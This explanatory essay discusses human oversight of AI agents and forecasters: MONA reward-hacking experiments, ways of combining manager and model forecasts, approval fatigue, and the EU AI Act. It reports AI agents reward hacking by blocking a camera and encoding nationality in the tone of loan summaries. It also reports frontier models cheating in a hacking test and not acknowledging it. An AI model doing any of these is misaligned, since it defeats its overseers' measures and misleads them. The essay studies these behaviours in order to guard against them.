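In the camera experiment, the approval came from a calculation that nobody could do for a real company. Heath tried to replace that calculation with a forecast learned from examples in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026). Heath fitted one formula to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to a blocked camera. The approval was the difference between the two predictions.

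| Training | Blocked the camera | Did the task as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm the original result, but they use only data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Heath did not retrain the agents.

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. The agent failed at the task in about 88 percent of attempts, so it had little chance of pushing a second box into the hole. It also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath suggests that the agents were undertrained. Longer training might have produced the intended behaviour or brought back the blocked camera. Heath also used very simple formulas and mostly ran each version once. The experiment doesn't yet show how accurate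 a learned forecast has to be.

### Simulated and real outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that depends on outcomes. In a third setting, an agent summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would raise the reward. They calculated approval by having a separate, frozen model finish the task from the agent's summary and scoring its decision. The reward hack returned, even though the agent was still optimizing only one step ahead. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions followed the hints.

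The apparent conflict with Liang and colleagues' success with simulated outcomes comes from a difference in what the agents could manipulate. In the shop, the simulated outcome showed the rater whether a television had the right feature, and nothing the chatbot said could change that. In the camera setting, the real outcome depended on what the camera recorded, and the agent could move a box in front of it.

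| Source of the reward | What the agent can still exploit |
| --- | --- |
| A rating straight after the conversation | The rater's beliefs about what will happen |
| A rating after a simulated outcome | Mistakes the simulator already makes |
| MONA's approval | How good the current step looks to the overseer |
| The real outcome | Anything that affects how people measure it, including earlier steps |

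The loan experiment shows that a simulation isn't automatically safe either, since the agent could influence the frozen model through text that the model read. A simulated year of the support policy would be fairly well protected from the agent's influence if it started from the policy's rules and the company's own records, but less so if simulated staff made decisions from notes the agent had written.

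Some disagreement remains. Farquhar and colleagues discuss Liang and colleagues' method and regard flattery as a problem within a single step. They think it will be safer to keep using foresight for future systems that far exceed human ability, and to address flattery in other ways, such as giving overseers better help. That is a judgment about which failure is more dangerous, and neither set of experiments tested it. The shopping results are a good reason to add simulated outcomes for a chatbot that only gives advice, but rewarding real results is much riskier for an agent that also runs the help desk and keeps its records.

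### Strategies no overseer would approve

An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn good actions that look like mistakes to its overseer, whether in Go, medicine or business. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts, but after the game they recognized it as brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would have rejected it.

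Farquhar and colleagues accept this, but they reply that Go has a perfectly specified reward, because a win counts the same however strange the moves were. When the reward is only an imperfect measure of what people want, a baffling strategy with a high score may be brilliant, or it may exploit a flaw in the measure. People often can't tell which, so they would have to accept both kinds or neither. Farquhar and colleagues would give up some brilliant strategies to avoid the harmful ones.

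The MONA paper also shows that its method doesn't limit an agent to copying people. If the approval given to each possible action accurately predicts how well an expert would do by taking over after it, the agent scores at least as well as the expert, because at every step it picks the action that leaves the expert in the best position. But the agent wouldn't choose a move whose value depends on many more unfamiliar moves, since the expert wouldn't know how to follow it up.

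Giving up hindsight feedback may do less harm to performance for long-horizon actions than for Go. A program can finish a game of Go in minutes and learn from the result, but the support company would wait a year to learn how many customers left, and it might have replaced the agent by then. The company would have to choose between someone's forecast and an early proxy such as satisfaction scores, which an agent that runs the help desk can influence.

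In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They advised developers to watch for reward hacking and correct it when they found it, except where even rare, well-hidden failures would be unacceptable. They compared training an agent against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the most resistant bacteria alive. The agent may stop only the behavior that the monitor detects.

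### Forecasts the agent cannot influence

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the overseer delegate the approval forecast to a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team. An AI forecaster could also do this, since the best ones do well on short-range public questions. The agent could then learn any plan that makes sense to the predictor, even one the overseer couldn't have thought of.

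However, even an accurate forecast can reward a hack if it predicts the wrong measure. Farquhar and colleagues imagine traders betting on how well the loan agent will score. The traders might notice the hints about nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it was so promising. Likewise, if the support agent has arranged to survey only customers who received a credit, a good forecaster will predict higher satisfaction scores. The manager should instead ask forecasters how many of today's subscribers will cancel within twelve months, and count the cancellations from billing records that the agent can't edit.

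Even after asking the right question, a manager should defer to a forecast of an agent's action only when the agent cannot influence the forecast's source. An AI forecaster that reads the agent's own case for the new policy is in much the same position as a customer listening to the shopping chatbot. A formula that counts repeated faults is no safer if the agent decides which complaints count as repeats. The loan experiment showed that freezing the forecaster doesn't solve this, because the agent can still change what the forecaster reads.

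The condition is stricter in training than for a single decision. If an agent is rewarded by the same forecaster thousands of times, it can find the forecaster's mistakes by trial and error, without any persuasion. An agent that has never trained against the forecaster has had no chance to do this, although it may have learned to persuade similar models.

A company could refit its formula every year, but the data would then include the results of the agent's own policies. If the agent had influenced how staff recorded those results, the next formula would be fitted to distorted records. The company could fit the formula only to older cases, which would miss recent changes, or check a random sample of the new records by hand.

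Before deciding, the manager can check whether the agent's explanation has skewed the forecast by running the forecaster in two separate sessions. Both would get the policy's rules and the company's records, but only one would get the explanation. Suppose the chance of heavy losses is 70 percent without the explanation and 40 percent with it. The lower forecast may be justified if the explanation contains a real fact, such as a plan to send every third report of the same fault to an engineer, and the manager can confirm that the plan is in the policy's rules. If the explanation only describes the same rules more favourably, the manager should use the 70 percent forecast.

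## Dividing the judgment between overseer and model

If a manager estimates a 20 percent chance of heavy losses from the support policy and an AI forecaster estimates 70 percent, the manager can use both forecasts. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and the proposals differ in which part of the work they leave to the person.

### People observe and a formula combines

In the arrangement with the longest record, people supply the observations and a formula adds them up. The manager might rate every proposal from 0 to 3 on a few fixed questions, such as how many complaints come from real faults and whether a customer can still reach an engineer. Wittman's electroshock scale worked this way. In the Hodgkin's disease study, the doctors' observations predicted survival, although their overall ratings did not. The formula can only use answers to questions someone thought to ask.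 Until outcomes are known, the company will probably have to weight those answers equally.

Organizations have been reluctant to go this far. In 1979, Dawes knew of four American universities that selected applicants with a formula, and even these used it only as a first screen, after which people chose among the applicants above a cut-off. A Veterans Administration hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling neurotic from psychotic patients because it made "obvious errors", although neither Dawes nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who did better. Those errors justified dropping the formula only if the clinicians made fewer errors in total.

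### Averaging a person and a model

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, combined managers' forecasts with those of simple statistical models in five business situations. The combination beat both the manager and the model in all five. On average, it accounted for nine percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two alone, a 16 percent improvement. They also examined a rule of thumb that weights the manager and the model equally.

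Averaging helps because some of the errors cancel out. Suppose that neither forecast is too high or too low on average. If the model's typical error is σ_m, the manager's is σ_p and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the average has an expected squared error of

(σ_m² + σ_p² + 2ρσ_mσ_p)/4

If the manager's and the model's errors are uncorrelated, the average of their forecasts is more accurate than the model's alone as long as the manager's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, that limit falls to about 1.1 times. Errors are more likely to be correlated when the manager and the model use the same documents.

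The Brier score of the average of two probabilities, p₁ and p₂, is the mean of their two scores minus (p₁ − p₂)²/4. The manager's 20 percent and the forecaster's 70 percent average to 45 percent, which has a score 0.0625 lower, and so better, than the mean of their scores whether or not the losses occur. The average still scores worse than whichever forecast was closer to the outcome. Averaging also works badly in a broken-leg case, because the forecast of the person who knows the decisive fact gets only half the weight.

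Economic forecasters adjust their models' predictions by hand. *Man vs. Model?* (1990) compared the predictions of four prominent forecasters who did this against those of three models run without adjustment. The adjusted forecasts tended to be more accurate, with important exceptions. The study also compared forecasts from the same model before and after adjustment, and the adjustments helped more often than not. But forecasters tended to adjust too much, so smaller adjustments would probably have helped more. Averaging the adjusted and unadjusted forecasts would have halved every adjustment.

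People look better in these results than in most of the clinical studies, probably in part because a manager knows about next month's advertising campaign, which a simple sales model leaves out. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study of managers who could override a model that recommended which products to stock. Their discretion was most useful where the model had little past data or conditions were uncertain. It made decisions worse at independent stores, whose owners preferred to stock less. There, 37 percent of the managers' overrides were downward, compared with 7 percent at company stores. A support manager whose bonus depends on satisfaction scores may have a similar bias, and probably shouldn't get half the weight in a forecast of customer losses.

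### Passing selected cases to a person

In *learning to defer*, a system learns which cases to answer itself and which to pass to a person. (Here it is the system that defers to the person, the reverse of the usual meaning in this subject.) Let m(x) be the chance that the formula is right about a case with recorded data x, h(x) the chance that the person is right, and c the cost of the person's time, measured on the same scale. The system passes the case on when

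h(x) − c > m(x)

Suppose the support company has a formula that predicts whether a refund will keep a customer, and reviewing a case is worthwhile only if it improves accuracy by more than five percentage points.

| Kind of refund | Formula right | Person right | Who should decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine | 97% | 92% | Formula |
| New product | 60% | 62% | Formula |
| Customer with a special contract | 75% | 95% | Person |

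A simpler system might send the manager the cases where the formula is least certain. It would then hand over refunds for new products, where a person barely does better than the formula, and might decide the special contracts itself.

To learn this rule, the system needs many past cases that record both the person's prediction and the outcome. A company could collect these for refunds within months, but not for a support policy it rewrites once a year. The company could instead send a person every decision that is unprecedented or hard to reverse. This seems sensible, though it relies on a guess about where human judgment helps. Even if a formula can't reliably predict the effects of a new policy, the manager may not predict them any better.

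### The support policy from proposal to score

A company can also follow the model by default but allow overrides, as long as it limits them, records the reasons and scores the results later. Dawes recommended that clinicians record their predictions in advance because people remember the exceptions that proved them right.

The support company could combine this rule with averaging. Before anyone makes a forecast, it decides what to ask: whether the new policy will raise yearly losses by at least one percentage point. It also sets the stakes at $100,000 to gain and $300,000 to lose, so it will refuse any policy with more than a 25 percent chance of that rise.

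The manager reads transcripts, phones some customers, lists the relevant facts and writes down an estimate of 20 percent. The AI forecaster receives the policy's rules, the company's records and the list of facts, but not the manager's estimate or the agent's argument for the policy. It gives 70 percent. Neither the manager nor the forecaster has a track record on questions like this one, so the company takes the average, 45 percent, and refuses.

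The manager objects that engineers are about to fix the bug behind most of the complaints, a fact missing from the list. The company accepts an objection only if it rests on a specific fact that the forecaster lacked and that somebody else can check. A colleague confirms the date of the fix with the engineers and runs the forecaster again, and it now gives 40 percent. The manager already knew about the fix and stays at 20 percent, so the average is 30 percent and the answer is still no.

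The agent then proposes a version that sends the second report of any fault to an engineer. The forecaster gives this version 22 percent and the manager 10. The average is 16 percent, so the company tries the version on 10,000 randomly chosen subscribers and keeps the other 30,000 on the old policy. After a year, 10.4 percent of the first group and 10.2 percent of the second have left. The 0.2-point difference has a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so a rise of a full point is unlikely. The company counts the outcome as 0 and records Brier scores of 0.048 for the forecaster, 0.010 for the manager and 0.026 for the average.

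One result is far too little evidence to justify giving the manager more weight next time. The company also never learns what the original version would have done.

One weakness of this procedure is that the manager looked for another fact only after an unwelcome answer. If managers keep adding favourable facts until the forecast drops below 25 percent, the company will approve too many policies. To counter this, the company could have a colleague spend as long looking for unfavourable facts before each new run.

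### Predicting what will happen and deciding what matters

In the example, a model helps estimate the chance of heavy losses, but people decide how bad those losses would be. A good argument for leaving that decision to people is that cancellations can show that a forecast was wrong, but not how much a company ought to care about customers with unrepaired faults. A good forecasting record therefore doesn't qualify a model to make that decision. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes the related point that public officials need discretion in each case to balance goals that are often ambiguous and in conflict.

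In practice, forecasts and values are hard to separate. Green describes experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score led them to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, apparently without their noticing. A manager who sees a 70 percent chance of heavy losses may stop thinking about the support staff's workload.

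The choice of what to forecast is also a value judgment. A forecast of cancellations leaves out customers who put up with a fault because switching products would be too much trouble. Estimating the stakes also requires forecasting, since the $300,000 loss depends on how long the customers who cancel would otherwise have stayed.

Deciding what the stakes are before seeing the forecast, as the company did, prevents the forecast from influencing that decision. Asking for forecasts of several outcomes makes it harder to overlook what the main forecast leaves out. Someone still has to choose which outcomes to forecast, so the company should record that choice where others can dispute it.

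### Accountability and the right to a human decision

If a manager defers to a forecast and customers leave, nobody may seem responsible. But requiring a person's approval can also lead to blaming the wrong people. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that such rules shift responsibility from the leaders who chose an algorithm to front-line staff with little power over it. Green would require an agency to justify its use of the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before starting. In the support company, the executives who adopted the forecaster could be responsible for its record and the 25 percent threshold, while the manager could be responsible for the facts on the list.

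The subscribers have a separate claim. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish the person who gives an agent its authority from the people its actions affect. Those people need to be told about a decision, be able to contest it, and get a remedy if it harms them. Zhu and Cai also warn that having a takeover button available doesn't prove that somebody is in control.

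Some people think that a person should make any decision that seriously affects an individual. The EU's data protection law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", but Green points out that such laws, as written, let token human involvement avoid the restriction. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a formula called COMPAS to inform sentences but not to determine them. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the COMPAS score. Green notes that there is no reason to use a score that may only support decisions judges would have reached anyway.

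Dawes argued that ignoring a better formula is itself unethical. Dawes once overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her on numbers alone, without an interview to find out what she was like. Dawes agreed that the department couldn't tell what she was like, but thought an interview wouldn't have helped. Her grades summed up three and a half years of work, and Dawes thought it conceited to believe, without evidence, that a half-hour conversation would be fairer. Exceptions also harm other applicants, because a school that admits someone with a low score for a special talent has to reject someone with a higher score who may have had an equally impressive one.

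Dawes (2002), in *The Ethics of Using or Not Using Statistical Prediction Rules*, drew the stricter conclusion that professionals should use a well-validated rule where it predicts better than they do, and take no part in the prediction themselves. Dawes specifically rejected using such rules in psychology merely to inform a professional's intuition.

This is a strong argument for following a tested formula in hiring or college admissions. It doesn't yet apply to an AI forecast of an untried policy, because nobody has shown that the forecast is better than the manager's. It also doesn't rule out every kind of hearing. If a rejected applicant points out that the school recorded the wrong grades, a person can correct the record and still leave the prediction to the formula.

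### Skill loss and approval fatigue

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents ask for permission so often that people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. People also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they gradually lose the knowledge needed to notice a bad step. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared for a system's rare failures as the system becomes more capable.

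The agent may also get worse if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, because it could learn to write the confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people accept. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but haven't measured it. Much of their other evidence comes from earlier kinds of automation, studies of chatbots and developers' own accounts, so it doesn't show how quickly an overseer of agents would lose skill.

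People might adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize while keeping track of a longer plan. The difference is real, but we can't infer from it how far people can adapt.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's, review related actions together, take turns at the job and regularly do the work without AI. Companies can also plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the overseer catches. A precise estimate requires many planted errors, because an overseer who catches 18 out of 20 could have a true catch rate from about 68 to 99 percent. The method also tests attention better than foresight. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

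Approval fatigue is a reason not to make a person approve everything, at least as much as it is a reason not to defer. If an agent issues 300 refunds a day and each takes a minute to review, the manager spends five hours approving refunds. If a tested formula handled 290 of them, the manager could investigate the other ten properly. Skill loss is harder to avoid, because the manager would then see few ordinary cases, and practice without AI takes time. Few managers have had enough feedback to become good at predicting slow effects, so the greater risk is that they lose their knowledge of the product and its customers.

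### Whether the adviser is honest

Overseers also have reason to doubt the honesty of AI forecasters, because the language models they are built on sometimes cheat when they work as agents. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking ability by having them search for a hidden piece of text within set limits. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside those limits or did something the rules prohibited, and it hadn't specifically prompted any model to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, each model had 475 runs, and the cheating rates included 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. The true rates could be higher, because a language model checked the runs and may have missed some cases.

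Asking the models about the cheating helped little. CyberScoop reports that they failed to acknowledge it and that, when a user challenged them, they called it wrong in less than half of their responses. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers suspect that the cheating results from how developers train the models.

These rates don't carry over directly to forecasting, because the agents could reach their goal by a shortcut, while there is no answer key for next year's cancellations. A forecaster could still report a search it never made, or shift its probability towards what it expects the manager to want. The manager can check for both on the same day. Opening some of the cited records tests the first, and running the forecaster twice, with a note saying that the manager likes the policy and then one saying that the manager dislikes it, tests the second. If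 the probability changes between runs, the manager has a reason to distrust it.

Brier scores eventually penalize distorted forecasts, whatever the cause, but a forecaster that distorted only a few important answers could keep a good average score. Even with these checks, the agent must not be able to influence the forecast's source. Cheating rates also differ between models, so the company should check each model's record before relying on it. A person's advice can be slanted too, as it was at the independent stores.

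### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
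- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt.

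None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set a start date of 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU laws. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't. An agent that ranks job applicants would generally count as high-risk, but one that rewrites a software company's support policy probably wouldn't.

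Article 14 doesn't forbid overseers to defer, and it sets no standard for their accuracy. Green's main criticism of such policies, including a 2021 draft of the Act, is that they assume abilities people lack. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check a system. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. London police thought a facial recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were. But staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. Green's criticism still fits the bail and hiring records, where most overrides did harm.

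Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overrides, and should add anything essential that the algorithm leaves out. That is good advice for omissions that somebody can anticipate, but it doesn't help with ones that nobody does, such as a broken leg, so there is still a reason to have a person who can step in.

In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of overreliance. A warning from the developer won't do much to help an overseer who has 300 approvals to get through in a morning.

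It is also unclear how a regulator would check that oversight works, a question that *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses. A stop button shows only that an overseer could have intervened. A regulator could plant errors to measure how often the overseer notices problems, and score overrides to measure whether intervening improved the outcome.
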